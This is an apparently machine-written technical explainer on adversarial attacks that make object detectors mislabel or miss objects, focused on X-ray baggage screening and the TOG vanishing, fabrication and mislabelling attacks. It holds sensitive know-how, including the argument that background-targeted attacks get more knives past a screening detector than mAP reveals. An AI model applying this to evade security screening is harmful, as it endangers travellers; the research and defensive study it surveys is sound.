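# Hiding objects from detectors: untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks, with X-ray security screening as the main case

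## How detectors find objects in photographs and X-ray scans

An object detector is a computer model, now almost always a neural network, that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class label, such as "dog" or "scissors", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, and airports and metro stations use them to draw inspectors' attention to prohibited items in baggage. An adversarial attack on a detector alters its input, or the scene in front of its sensor, so that the output is wrong. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong output (a targeted attack). If that output is "background", a successful attack makes the detector miss the object. Most research on such attacks has used photographs. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extended them to X-ray baggage scans, where the missed object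 may be a weapon.

### From an image to a short list of boxes

A detector receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. The layers of its network turn this grid into coarser ones, called feature maps, in which each cell summarises the patterns in its part of the picture. The network uses the feature maps to compute candidate boxes, far more than there are objects. The smaller version of SSD, a detector from 2016, scores 8,732 boxes for each image.

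*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups detectors by how they produce candidate boxes. Many start from anchor boxes, which are rectangles of various sizes and proportions spread over the whole image, and compute how far to shift and stretch each one. Others, such as FCOS, predict the box coordinates directly. SSD and most of the YOLO family locate and classify objects in one pass. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that probably contain an object, then classifying and refining them.

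The detector gives each candidate box a score for every class. Suppose four candidates lie on or near the cup, with confidences for "cup" of 0.92, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.15, and the thousands of boxes on bare desk and wall score close to zero. The detector then discards every box below a confidence threshold, say 0.5, even if the box scores 0.49. Whoever runs the detector sets this threshold, and raising it produces fewer false boxes but more missed objects.

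Three boxes are left for one cup. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the detector deletes the box with the lower confidence. The final output is one cup at 0.92 and, by the same steps, one laptop. If the 0.92 box had been missing, the 0.85 box would have survived, so a detector rarely misses an object because a single candidate fails.

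### Three ways to mark a box as empty

Nearly all candidates cover nothing of interest, and a detector needs some means of recording that.

Faster R-CNN and SSD use a background class. A detector for five kinds of object computes six scores per box, and a function called softmax turns the six into probabilities that add up to 1. A box on the cup might get 0.92 for "cup", 0.05 for "background" and 0.03 for everything else. Because the sum is fixed, "background" can rise only if the object classes fall. (Faster R-CNN also has an object-or-not estimate in its first stage, which selects the regions worth classifying. The background class does its work in the second stage.)

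For each box, YOLOv3 (2018) computes an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object, and a separate probability for each class. It multiplies the two to get the confidence. For example, an objectness of 0.95 and a class probability of 0.97 give a confidence of 0.92. If the objectness drops to 0.10 and the class probability stays the same, the confidence drops to about 0.10.

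Detection transformers, which began with DETR in 2020, have a fixed number of output slots, 100 in the original model. Each slot outputs one box and one label, which can be "no object". For the desk photograph, 98 of the 100 slots should be labelled "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and all the other slots are trained towards "no object". This teaches the model not to produce duplicates, so it can work without non-maximum suppression, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

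Some detectors, such as RetinaNet, fit none of these patterns. RetinaNet scores each class independently and has no background class, so it treats a box as empty when all the scores are low. Papers on attacks tend to treat all these cases alike. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, classify an attack that makes an object vanish as a targeted attack whose target is either the background class or non-detection.

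### The training loss, and what an attacker does with it

A detector learns from images in which people have drawn the correct boxes and labels. A loss function turns the difference between the detector's output and these annotations into one number, and training changes the network's weights, its adjustable internal numbers, so as to make the loss smaller. Liu and colleagues write it in the usual two parts:

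L = L_cls + λ · L_loc

The classification part, L_cls, is in its simplest form −log(p), where p is the probability the detector gave the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The location part, L_loc, grows with the distance between the predicted box and the true one. It can be, for example, the sum of the squared differences between the four numbers that define each box. The factor λ sets the balance between the two parts. A candidate that matches no object has no true box, so it contributes only to the classification part, with "background" as its correct label. Detectors with an objectness score add a third term for that score.

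Current models keep this structure. *DERA* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) trains a baggage detector with one classification term and two location terms. The classification term, with weight 1, is a focal loss, a variant of −log(p) that gives less weight to candidates the model already classifies well. This helps when easy background boxes outnumber everything else. The first location term, with weight 5, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true box coordinates. The second, with weight 2, is a generalised form of IoU that still shows which way to move the predicted box when the two boxes do not touch.

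To lower the loss, training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Shifting all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the training loss makes the output worse, and repeating the step with a fresh gradient usually makes it worse still. The result is an image x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the accumulated change. Limiting the size of δ can keep the change too faint for a person to notice. The attacker may also use a different loss, one that is low when the detector gives a chosen wrong output, and shift the pixels to reduce it. Both methods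 leave the detector unchanged, so it handles unaltered images as well as before.

Computing this gradient requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access trains or downloads another model for the same task, computes the attack on this surrogate and uses it against the target, hoping that the two share weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that minimises a weighted sum of the losses of several surrogates, and note that attacks generally weaken as the attacker knows less. White-box results are therefore better evidence of the worst case, and transfer results are better evidence of what an outsider could do. Studies do not always distinguish between the two in their headline figures.

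### What a baggage scanner records

A camera records light that surfaces reflect. A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures what arrives on the other side. Each thin slice of a material removes the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it, and adding up the slices gives the attenuation law

I = I0 · exp(−μx)

where I0 is the intensity before the object, I the intensity behind it, x the thickness, and μ the attenuation coefficient, which depends on the density and atomic composition of the material and on the energy of the X-rays. If μx equals 1, 37 per cent of the radiation gets through. At twice the thickness it is 14 per cent. When two objects lie one behind the other, their exponents add: I = I0 · exp(−μ1x1 − μ2x2). In a photograph the front object hides the one behind it, whereas a scan shows both at once, superimposed, and the detector has to separate them.

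A reading at one energy gives only the product μx, which is not enough to separate material from thickness. Most scanners in service therefore measure at two energies. For one uniform material, the logarithm of I0/I equals μx at each energy, and dividing one value by the other cancels the thickness and leaves a ratio that depends only on the material. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) states that the low-energy reading responds mainly to atomic number and the high-energy reading mainly to density. When objects overlap, the readings mix several materials, so the ratio no longer separates material from thickness cleanly.

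Software turns the readings into a picture for the inspector. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) describes a look-up table that assigns a colour to each type of material. On common machines, organic matter is orange and metal is blue, and thicker or denser matter comes out darker. The picture shows an object's outline, thickness and type of material, but not its real colour. A red cup and a green cup of the same plastic therefore look alike, and a pattern on the surface leaves practically no trace. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks that alter surface texture, the standard method against cameras, have no effect through a scanner.

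### OPIXray and HiXray

Public collections of annotated baggage scans are few, partly because security scans are sensitive. Two of them matter most here.

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2020) introduced OPIXray in *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection*. It contains 8,885 images of five kinds of cutter: folding knives, straight knives, scissors, utility knives and multi-tool knives. The backgrounds are real scans, but software inserted the cutters, using a method that an airport uses to make training images for its inspectors. Professional inspectors drew the boxes around the cutters. The 1,776 test images are divided into three levels by how heavily other objects overlap the cutter. Every image contains at least one cutter, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms over harmless bags. Prohibited items are much rarer in real traffic. In SIXray, a collection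 of over a million scans from metro stations, fewer than 1 per cent of the images contain one.

HiXray is larger and more natural. Tao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection*, collected its images from daily inspections at an international airport and labelled 102,928 items in eight classes: two types of portable charger, laptops, tablets, mobile phones, water, cosmetics and lighters. Because the classes don't include guns or knives, a good score on HiXray doesn't show how well a detector finds weapons.

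### How researchers score a detector

Evaluators count a reported box as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, most often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of correct boxes and FP is the number of incorrect ones. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN), where FN is the number of objects it missed.

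Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence by taking the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the threshold varies. For example, if a class has four real objects and the detector's boxes, in order of falling confidence, are correct, correct, false and correct, the detector never finds the fourth object. Precision is 1 when it finds the first and second objects and 3/4 when it finds the third. Each object accounts for a quarter of the recall axis, so AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes. Some papers report it as a fraction and others on a scale from 0 to 100. For mAP50, an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a match. The stricter mAP50:95 averages over ten IoU thresholds from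 0.50 to 0.95.

mAP is convenient for ranking models and awkward for judging attacks. A fall can come from misses, from false boxes or from wrong labels, and the number does not reveal which. A wrong label even counts twice, as a miss for the true class and as a false box for the other one. Averages over classes also hide a good deal. When Wei and colleagues tested SSD on OPIXray, its mAP was 70.9, but the AP of the five classes ran from 35 to 93.

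### How well current detectors do on clean scans

In that first test on OPIXray, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 78.2 and FCOS 82.0. Five years later, Cani and colleagues trained ten newer detectors on six public collections and scored them all by the same rules. The detectors' mAP50 ranged from 79.0 to 92.8 on OPIXray and from 81.1 to 85.7 on HiXray. The results for five of the ten are representative. PIDray contains 47,677 scans in which some of the items are deliberately hidden, and EDS tests a detector on scans from a different machine than the one that produced its training images.

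| Detector (mAP50) | OPIXray | HiXray | PIDray | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 89.7 | 54.7 |
| YOLOv8 with the DOAM module | 79.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 42.2 |
| YOLOv8 with a part-transformer backbone | 90.6 | 84.1 | 89.8 | 58.8 |
| DINO (detection transformer) | 92.8 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 56.0 |
| Co-DETR (detection transformer) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 65.3 |

No design is best in every test. Wei and colleagues built DOAM, an add-on for detectors, to handle overlapping objects in X-ray images. In their own tests it raised accuracy by 3.1 points on SSD, 1.0 on YOLOv3 and 0.4 on FCOS. The gain was smaller on better detectors, and on YOLOv8 DOAM lowers accuracy. The EDS column is probably the most worrying for buyers, because a change of scanner alone lowers accuracy far more than any choice of model can raise it. Detectors also place boxes less precisely than the mAP50 figures suggest,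 since none scores above 42.9 on OPIXray under the stricter mAP50:95. That may not matter much at a checkpoint, because a person will look at the bag anyway.

Papers report misses less often than mAP. *GSA-YOLO* (2026) reports that the medium-sized YOLOv8 reached a precision of 91.2 per cent, a recall of 80.6 per cent and an mAP50 of 83.9 on HiXray. For every 1,000 labelled items, the detector therefore missed about 194 and drew about 78 false boxes. It made these errors without an attacker, so any count of misses under attack should be compared with this baseline.

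On PIDray, the same model scored 87.6 on scans with one prohibited item, 88.8 on scans with several, and 67.4 on scans where the item was deliberately hidden. The average of the three is 81.3, well below the 89.7 that Cani and colleagues obtained with a larger YOLOv8 on the same collection. The two results are not directly comparable because the model sizes, training splits and averaging methods differ, and comparisons across papers in this field are usually no more reliable.

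Recent scores still vary widely between datasets. In September 2026, Michael and colleagues reported results for a detector built on a model that takes the class names as text. Its AP50 (their name for mAP50) was 86.2 on PIDray and 77.3 on CLCXray, a collection of cutters and liquid containers. On STCray, which has 21 classes and systematically varies position, clutter and overlap, the same design scored 19.5, the best of the ten methods they compared.

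## Wrong label or no detection: a worked example with one knife

A detector examines an X-ray scan of a bag containing a folding knife. For a candidate box that fits the knife well, it assigns probabilities to its four classes: 0.05 to background, 0.80 to folding knife, 0.10 to scissors and 0.05 to utility knife. Because 0.80 is above the confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a folding knife. These numbers are made up to show how the results of an untargeted and a background-targeted attack can differ.

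### Two conditions for success

Let y be the true class of the object, x′ the altered image, and c(x′) the class with the highest probability for the box in x′. The attacks succeed under these conditions:

untargeted: c(x′) ≠ y

targeted: c(x′) = t, where the attacker chose t in advance and t ≠ y

A background-targeted attack sets t = background. Liu and colleagues judge X-Adv by the same rules. Their untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any label other than the true one, while their targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the assigned label.

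Every background-targeted success is also an untargeted success, since "background" is not "folding knife", but an untargeted success does not always hide the knife. Two of the three wrong answers for this box, "scissors" and "utility knife", still put a prohibited item on the inspector's screen. An inspector who sees a box labelled "scissors" will probably open the bag and find the knife.

The conditions so far apply to a single candidate box, but the detector scores many boxes on the same knife. For the knife as a whole, an untargeted attack succeeds if no reported box with the right label covers it, and a background-targeted attack succeeds if no reported box with any label covers it. "Covers" can mean an IoU of at least 0.5, as in ordinary scoring. The second condition still implies the first, but the attacker now has to defeat every well-placed box on the knife.

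Relabelling one box is therefore not enough. Non-maximum suppression usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a "scissors" box at 0.64 and a neighbouring "folding knife" box at 0.70 both survive. The attack has added a wrong detection without removing the correct one. *BadDet+* (2026) raises this problem for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger pattern. According to the paper, earlier work on relabelling backdoors did not reliably check whether the original detection remained beside the new one.

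### Where each loss pushes the scores

Softmax computes the probabilities from the raw score z that the network gives each class:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The untargeted attacker raises −log p(folding knife), which is the ordinary classification loss from training. The background-targeted attacker lowers −log p. Both losses have the form −log p_k for some class k, so one derivation covers them. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

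−log p_k = −z_k + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is −1 if j is k, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i), which is p_j again. Together:

∂(−log p_k) / ∂z_j = p_j − 1 if j = k, and p_j if j ≠ k

The untargeted attacker sets k to folding knife and moves the scores along this gradient. This pushes the folding knife score by 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 and every other class's score by that class's own probability. The background-targeted attacker sets k to background and moves the scores against the gradient, which reverses the signs. This pushes the background score by 1 − 0.05 = +0.95 and every object class's score by minus that class's own probability.

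The table shows these pushes, and what happens if the attacker adds the push to the scores, recomputes the probabilities and repeats.

| | Background | Folding knife | Scissors | Utility knife | Reported at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before the attack | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | folding knife |
| First untargeted push | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | |
| First background-targeted push | +0.95 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.05 | |
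| Probabilities after 4 untargeted steps | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.12 | nothing |
| Probabilities after 6 untargeted steps | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.13 | scissors |
| Probabilities after 3 background-targeted steps | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | nothing |

The untargeted loss depends only on the probability of "folding knife", not on which class replaces it. Its gradient pushes the most probable wrong class up hardest. Scissors start with twice the probability of background, so they get twice the push, and their lead grows with every step. After six steps the detector reports scissors at 0.64, and the alarm still sounds.

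On the way there, the attack passes through a stretch where no object class reaches 0.5. An attacker who happened to stop after four steps would have hidden the knife from a detector with that threshold, without having aimed for it. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.3, the detector would still report the knife at that point. The background-targeted result is more stable. After three steps no object class is above 0.20, and further steps lower the folding knife's probability again. (The number of steps means little in itself, because attack algorithms usually rescale the gradient before using it.)

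With a single object class, the difference between the two losses disappears. The probabilities of "face" and "background" add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount, and both losses push in the same direction. Much of the research on hiding people and faces uses one-class detectors or attacks only one class, which may be why the distinction took a while to matter. A baggage detector has several prohibited classes that look alike, so the choice of loss can determine whether the inspector gets an alarm.

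### From the scores to the image

Changing a score directly, such as by adding 0.10 to the score for scissors, is a simplification. An attacker can change only the input, and the network then recomputes all its outputs. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, each step changes the values of selected pixels and then clips them to the permitted range.

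Let g be the list of four pushes and J the matrix that holds the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel. By the chain rule, the corresponding push on the pixels is Jᵀg, and a small step of size α along it changes the scores by roughly α·J·Jᵀ·g. The matrix J·Jᵀ mixes the pushes. If the pixel changes that lower "folding knife" also strongly raise "background", an untargeted attack can end at "background" even though the push on the scores favoured scissors. The same pixels also affect the other candidate boxes, each with its own probabilities. A physical attacker controls only the objects being scanned, not individual pixels.

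So the loss alone does not determine whether an untargeted attack produces a wrong label or no detection. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) shows three attacks on Faster R-CNN using a single photograph of a person. All three used the same loss, which lowers the "person" score in every box on the person and gives more weight to boxes that fit well, but they differed in which pixels they could change. One left the person with no detection. The other two made the detector report a bird, with confidences of 96 and 76 per cent.

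The choice of boxes in the loss matters as well as the choice of class. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, optimised a small patch that could be pasted onto any face in a picture. They raised the average of −log p(face) over the anchor boxes that overlapped a real face with an IoU above 0.6. On the easiest part of their test set, the patch cut recall from 73.4 to 2.7 per cent. An unoptimised noise patch cut it only to 54.9 per cent, so most of the effect came from the optimisation and not from covering part of the face. But precision also fell, from 99.0 to 2.7 per cent, because the patch had come to look like a face and the detector drew boxes on it.

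By the argument above, this attack pushed the boxes on the real faces towards background. Its loss had no term for boxes that fit the patch and overlapped the face less, so the loss did not suppress them. Yang and colleagues then changed the loss to reduce the confidence of any box above a threshold, and the false boxes largely disappeared. Liu and colleagues do something similar in their targeted attack, where the loss compares all predicted boxes with the background class. If a detector has an objectness score, an attacker can lower that score instead.

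Experiments by Zhang and colleagues indicate how much harder it is to hide an object than to spoil its label. They ran both attacks on the same kind of material, 1,000 photographs of people, with full access to nine detectors and changes to at most 5 per cent of the person's area. To hide a person, they maximised the probability of "background", and any remaining box with sufficient overlap and confidence counted as a detection. To mislabel a person, they lowered the confidence of the correct class, and a remaining box counted only if its label was right. These are the two object-level conditions described above. The table gives the percentage of people still detected by five of the detectors under the strongest version of each attack.

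| Detector | Unaltered, any label | Hiding attack, any label | Unaltered, right label | Mislabelling attack, right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 2.0 | 97.7 | 1.2 |
| Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone | 99.6 | 10.7 | 99.5 | 3.9 |
| DETR | 99.6 | 5.2 | 99.4 | 4.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 97.3 | 0.3 | 96.9 | 0.4 |

Mislabelling succeeded more often than forcing the label "background" on eight of the nine detectors, as expected, since its condition is easier to meet. On the exception, Deformable DETR, the two rates differ by a tenth of a point. The gaps are small except on Mask R-CNN with the transformer backbone, so an attacker who can compute gradients on the target model usually loses little success by requiring "background". These figures don't show whether the same holds for an attacker without that access or for an attack on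 real luggage.

### Ten knives and two attacks

The usual metric can rank the two kinds of attack in the wrong order. Suppose the test set contains ten folding knives, and consider only the AP for that class.

Under attack A, the detector still finds five of the ten knives, but it also draws 20 false "folding knife" boxes and gives all of them higher confidence than the real knives. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, precision is zero for the first 20. It then rises with each real knife, from 1/21 to 2/22 and eventually to 5/25, or 0.20. Major competitions use an interpolated AP, which *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes as the mean precision at equally spaced recall levels. The precision at each level is the best the detector achieves at that recall or any higher one. With ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0, the first five get 0.20 each and the other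 five get zero, so the AP is 0.10.

Under attack B, the detector finds three knives and draws no false boxes. Precision is 1 at three of the ten recall levels and 0 at the rest, so the AP is 0.30.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 5 | 3 |
| Knives missed | 5 | 7 |
| False boxes | 20 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average precision | 0.10 | 0.30 |

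Attack A lowers AP far more than attack B, but B gets two more knives past the detector and leaves no stray boxes to draw attention to the bags. The AP gap is wider without interpolation, because A's score drops to about 0.06 while B's stays at 0.30. An attacker who wants inspectors to lose patience with the detector might prefer A, but B is better for someone with a knife in the bag. Liu and colleagues observed this reversal on X-ray images, where their untargeted attack lowered mAP further but their background-targeted attack caused more misses. Yang and colleagues, whose patches also produced false boxes, likewise call AP an unfair criterion for judging such attacks.

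False boxes can even overlap the object. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show street scenes in which a patch breaks one good box on a pedestrian into several small ones. Each has an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, so each counts as false and the pedestrian counts as missed. The mAP drops to nearly zero even though every person in these images still has a box and a car would still brake. They propose a stricter measure, which counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box at all, and counts an image as a success if this happens to at least one pedestrian in it. This measure suits street scenes better than bag scans, where items lie on top of one another. A box on a laptop could easily touch the knife's box, and the attack would then count as failed even though no box marked the knife.

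Counting misses is better than mAP here, but the count doesn't separate objects the detector failed to find from objects it mislabeled. If the detector has a scissors class, it could have reported some of the seven knives missed under attack B as scissors. Nguyen and colleagues note that the false negative rate in their survey also rises in both cases.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* handles this with separate success rates. Its vanishing rate is the share of objects detected in the unaltered image that no detection covers in the attacked image, which excludes objects the detector would have missed anyway. A second rate covers objects that the attack makes the detector label as a chosen class, and a third covers images in which the attack adds false objects. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019), which is not about attacks, similarly argues that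 mAP is a poor measure of how likely a detector is to miss an animal. It adds a score that treats all animals as one class, so mistaking one animal for another does not lower the score. A checkpoint evaluation could treat all prohibited items as one class in the same way.

Other papers measure confidence instead of boxes. *ARMOR* (2026), on defending detectors of cars in aerial images, uses the average confidence over all real objects as its direct measure of an attack's success, and AP to check for false boxes. Such an average ignores the detection threshold. If an attack lowers the confidence for each of ten knives from 0.90 to 0.55, the average is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports all ten. If another attack leaves six knives at 0.90 and lowers four to 0.10, the average is slightly higher, at 0.58, but the detector misses four knives.

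### What researchers mean by "targeted"

The mathematics is not in dispute, but the vocabulary is, and papers that use the same word often measure different things.

Liu and colleagues call hiding a targeted attack because the attacker chooses a label, "background", that the detector has to produce. Zhang and colleagues write that object vanishing "can be taken as a targeted attack", and they run mislabelling as the untargeted counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues apply the term most broadly. Their survey lists as targeted every attack whose only aim is to make objects vanish, including some that only lower the score of the object's class and contain no term for background. This usage reflects the outcome the attacker demands, but it fits less well when a detector has no background class, because the attacker then has no such label to choose.

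In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead describe their attack, which hides aircraft from detectors in aerial images, as untargeted. Their loss lowers the objectness scores of the detected objects and contains no class label, so in that sense the attacker has not chosen an answer for the detector to give. This usage reflects how the attack works inside the model, but it gives the same name to an attack that makes the detector label a knife as scissors and one that makes it miss the knife, although the consequences differ.

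Zhu and colleagues take a third position, arguing that disappearance is a special case of misclassification if "background" is treated as a special category. That is correct for detectors with a background class, and it explains why one loss can produce either result. But it also affects how they count disappearances. Their "disappearing attack" succeeds when no box of the correct category overlaps the object, so the person whom Faster R-CNN labelled a bird at 96 per cent counts as having disappeared. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for remote sensing, similarly defines object disappearance as the absence of a valid box of the same class. A reader who takes such a disappearance rate literally may overestimate how many objects the detector left unmarked.

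Research on backdoors has added another meaning of "targeted". In *DETOUR* (2026), a "targeted disappearance attack" removes all objects of one chosen class, and an "untargeted disappearance attack" removes every object in the image. *BadDet+* makes much the same distinction. "Targeted" here describes which objects are attacked, since both attacks make the detector miss objects. But *DETOUR* also uses the word to describe the detector's output, as in its "targeted misclassification attack", which gives all objects one chosen label. *ODPure* (2026), a defence against backdoors, avoids the ambiguity by naming the outcomes: misclassification, disappearance and generation.

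From here on, an attack is "targeted", in Liu and colleagues' sense, if the attacker chooses the detector's answer in advance and only that answer counts as success. This holds whatever loss the attacker uses. CBA's goal is therefore background-targeted, even though its loss acts on objectness. The disappearing attack of Zhu and colleagues is untargeted, because a wrong label such as "bird" also counts as success.

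## Three attack goals on the same detectors: the TOG experiments of 2020

Before Zhang and colleagues compared hiding people with mislabelling them, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology used one algorithm to pursue three attack goals against the same detectors. In *TOG* (short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient"), Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) call these goals vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. Vanishing made detectors miss every object in a photograph, fabrication made them report objects that were not there, and mislabelling kept the right boxes but gave them wrong labels. Vanishing is a background-targeted attack on everything in the image, and mislabelling is the same as relabelling. Fabrication is harder to classify, because the attacker wants false boxes but does not choose their positions or classes.

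### One update rule

Like other attacks of this kind, TOG leaves the weights alone and changes the image step by step:

x′(t+1) = clip[ x′(t) − α · sign( ∂L\*(x′(t), O\*) / ∂x′(t) ) ]

Here x′(t) is the image after t steps, O\* is the output the attacker wants, and L\* is a loss measured against that output. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount α. The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The attacker changes the goal by changing only O\* and the sign of the loss.

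| Goal | Desired output O\* | Loss L\* |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | no objects | the training loss |
| Fabrication | what the detector reports on the clean image | the training loss with its sign reversed |
| Mislabelling | the same boxes with wrong labels | the training loss |

Chow and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. The "most-likely" target is the class with the second-highest probability for the box, and the "least-likely" target is the class with the lowest. For the folding knife in the worked example, these would be scissors and utility knife, respectively.

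### Which terms of the loss do the work

Chow and colleagues derive the attacks for YOLOv3, whose loss they write as

L = L_obj + λ_noobj · L_noobj + λ_loc · L_loc + L_prob

During training, each real object is assigned to one candidate box, which is called responsible for it. L_obj is the sum of −log C over the responsible boxes, where C is the objectness score, so it is low when their objectness is high. L_noobj is the sum of −log(1 − C) over all the other boxes, so it is low when their objectness is close to zero. L_loc measures how far the responsible boxes are from the true positions and sizes, and L_prob measures how far their class probabilities are from the true labels. The two λ factors are weights.

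If the desired output is empty, no candidate box is responsible for anything. L_obj, L_loc and L_prob then have nothing to add up, and the loss shrinks to

L = λ_noobj · Σ −log(1 − C)

with the sum running over every candidate box. The vanishing attack therefore ignores labels and positions and lowers objectness everywhere. YOLOv3 computes C from a raw score s by the formula C = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the derivative of −log(1 − C) with respect to s is simply C. A box with an objectness of 0.95 gets a downward push of 0.95, and a box with 0.01 gets a push of 0.01. Most of the pressure on an individual box thus falls on the ones the detector was about to report and on their near-duplicates, any of which could otherwise give the object away. Since YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by class probability, low objectness also suppresses every class at once, and the knife cannot reappear as scissors.

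SSD has a background class instead of an objectness score. An empty desired output makes "background" the correct label for every candidate box, so the attack works as in the knife example.

The mislabelling attack uses all four loss terms. L_prob pulls the labels towards the wrong classes, while the other three keep the rest of the output unchanged. L_obj keeps the objects' boxes confident, L_noobj keeps the empty boxes empty, and L_loc keeps the boxes in place.

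Fabrication reverses the whole loss. The reversed L_obj lowers the objectness of the real objects' boxes, which by itself would hide them, while the reversed L_noobj raises the objectness of all the other boxes. At an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLOv3 scores 10,647 candidate boxes. Suppose the image contains two objects whose boxes have an objectness of 0.95, and the other 10,645 boxes are at 0.001. The derivative of −log C with respect to s is C − 1, so each object box gets a downward push of only 0.05, or 0.10 for the two together. The upward push on each empty box equals its objectness, 0.001, but together these pushes come to about 10.6 (before weighting by λ_noobj). As an empty box's objectness rises, so does the push on it, so its objectness rises faster and the image fills with detections.

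### The same low score for opposite failures

Chow and colleagues tested four detectors on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 4,952 test images, and one on 5,000 test images from the larger COCO collection. YOLOv3-D and YOLOv3-M are versions of YOLOv3 with a large and a lightweight feature network respectively. SSD300 and SSD512 differ in input resolution. All per-image attacks were white-box and took at most ten steps. They changed no pixel value by more than 3.1 per cent of the full range, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can hardly see. The table gives mAP in per cent.

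| Attack | YOLOv3-D (VOC) | YOLOv3-M (VOC) | SSD300 (VOC) | SSD512 (VOC) | YOLOv3-D (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 72.51 | 78.09 | 79.83 | 54.89 |
| Vanishing | 0.31 | 0.58 | 5.58 | 9.90 | 0.51 |
| Fabrication | 1.41 | 3.37 | 7.34 | 8.34 | 5.89 |
| Mislabelling, most-likely label | 4.58 | 3.75 | 2.81 | 2.22 | 7.02 |
| Mislabelling, least-likely label | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
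| Universal | 14.16 | 20.44 | 31.80 | 46.17 | 12.73 |

Every attack computed for the individual image brings mAP below 10, so mAP barely distinguishes the three goals, but their effects on the detections are very different. In one test photograph of a person on a bicycle, SSD300 detects both when the image is unaltered. It detects nothing after the vanishing attack and covers the picture with confident false boxes after the fabrication attack. The most-likely version of the mislabelling attack makes it label the rider a dog and the bicycle a horse, and the least-likely version makes it label each of them a bus, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

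The group's next paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, confirmed the pattern on whole test sets by counting the reported boxes. On YOLOv3-D, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN, vanishing sharply reduced the number of boxes at every confidence threshold and fabrication sharply increased it. Mislabelling left the number almost unchanged. An operator who monitored only the number of detections would notice fabrication, might notice vanishing, and would have no reason to suspect mislabelling.

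The same paper measured how often mislabelling produced the label the attacker wanted. With least-likely targets, nearly all objects got a wrong label, but fewer than 80 per cent got the chosen one. Most-likely targets produced the chosen label more often. However, mAP was lower with least-likely targets on all six combinations of detector and test set, so they looked like the stronger attack by that measure. For baggage screening, the choice of label matters more than the success rate or mAP, because some detectors also have classes for permitted items such as laptops, and a knife labelled "laptop" could pass as easily as one with no box.

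### A separate untargeted attack

The first report used the reversed training loss for fabrication. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses almost the same rule for an untargeted attack. The main difference is that the loss compares the output with the true annotations instead of the detector's own clean output. The fabrication attack now uses only the objectness part of the loss, measured against an empty output, and changes the pixels to raise it. The vanishing attack uses the same rule with the opposite sign, to lower that loss.

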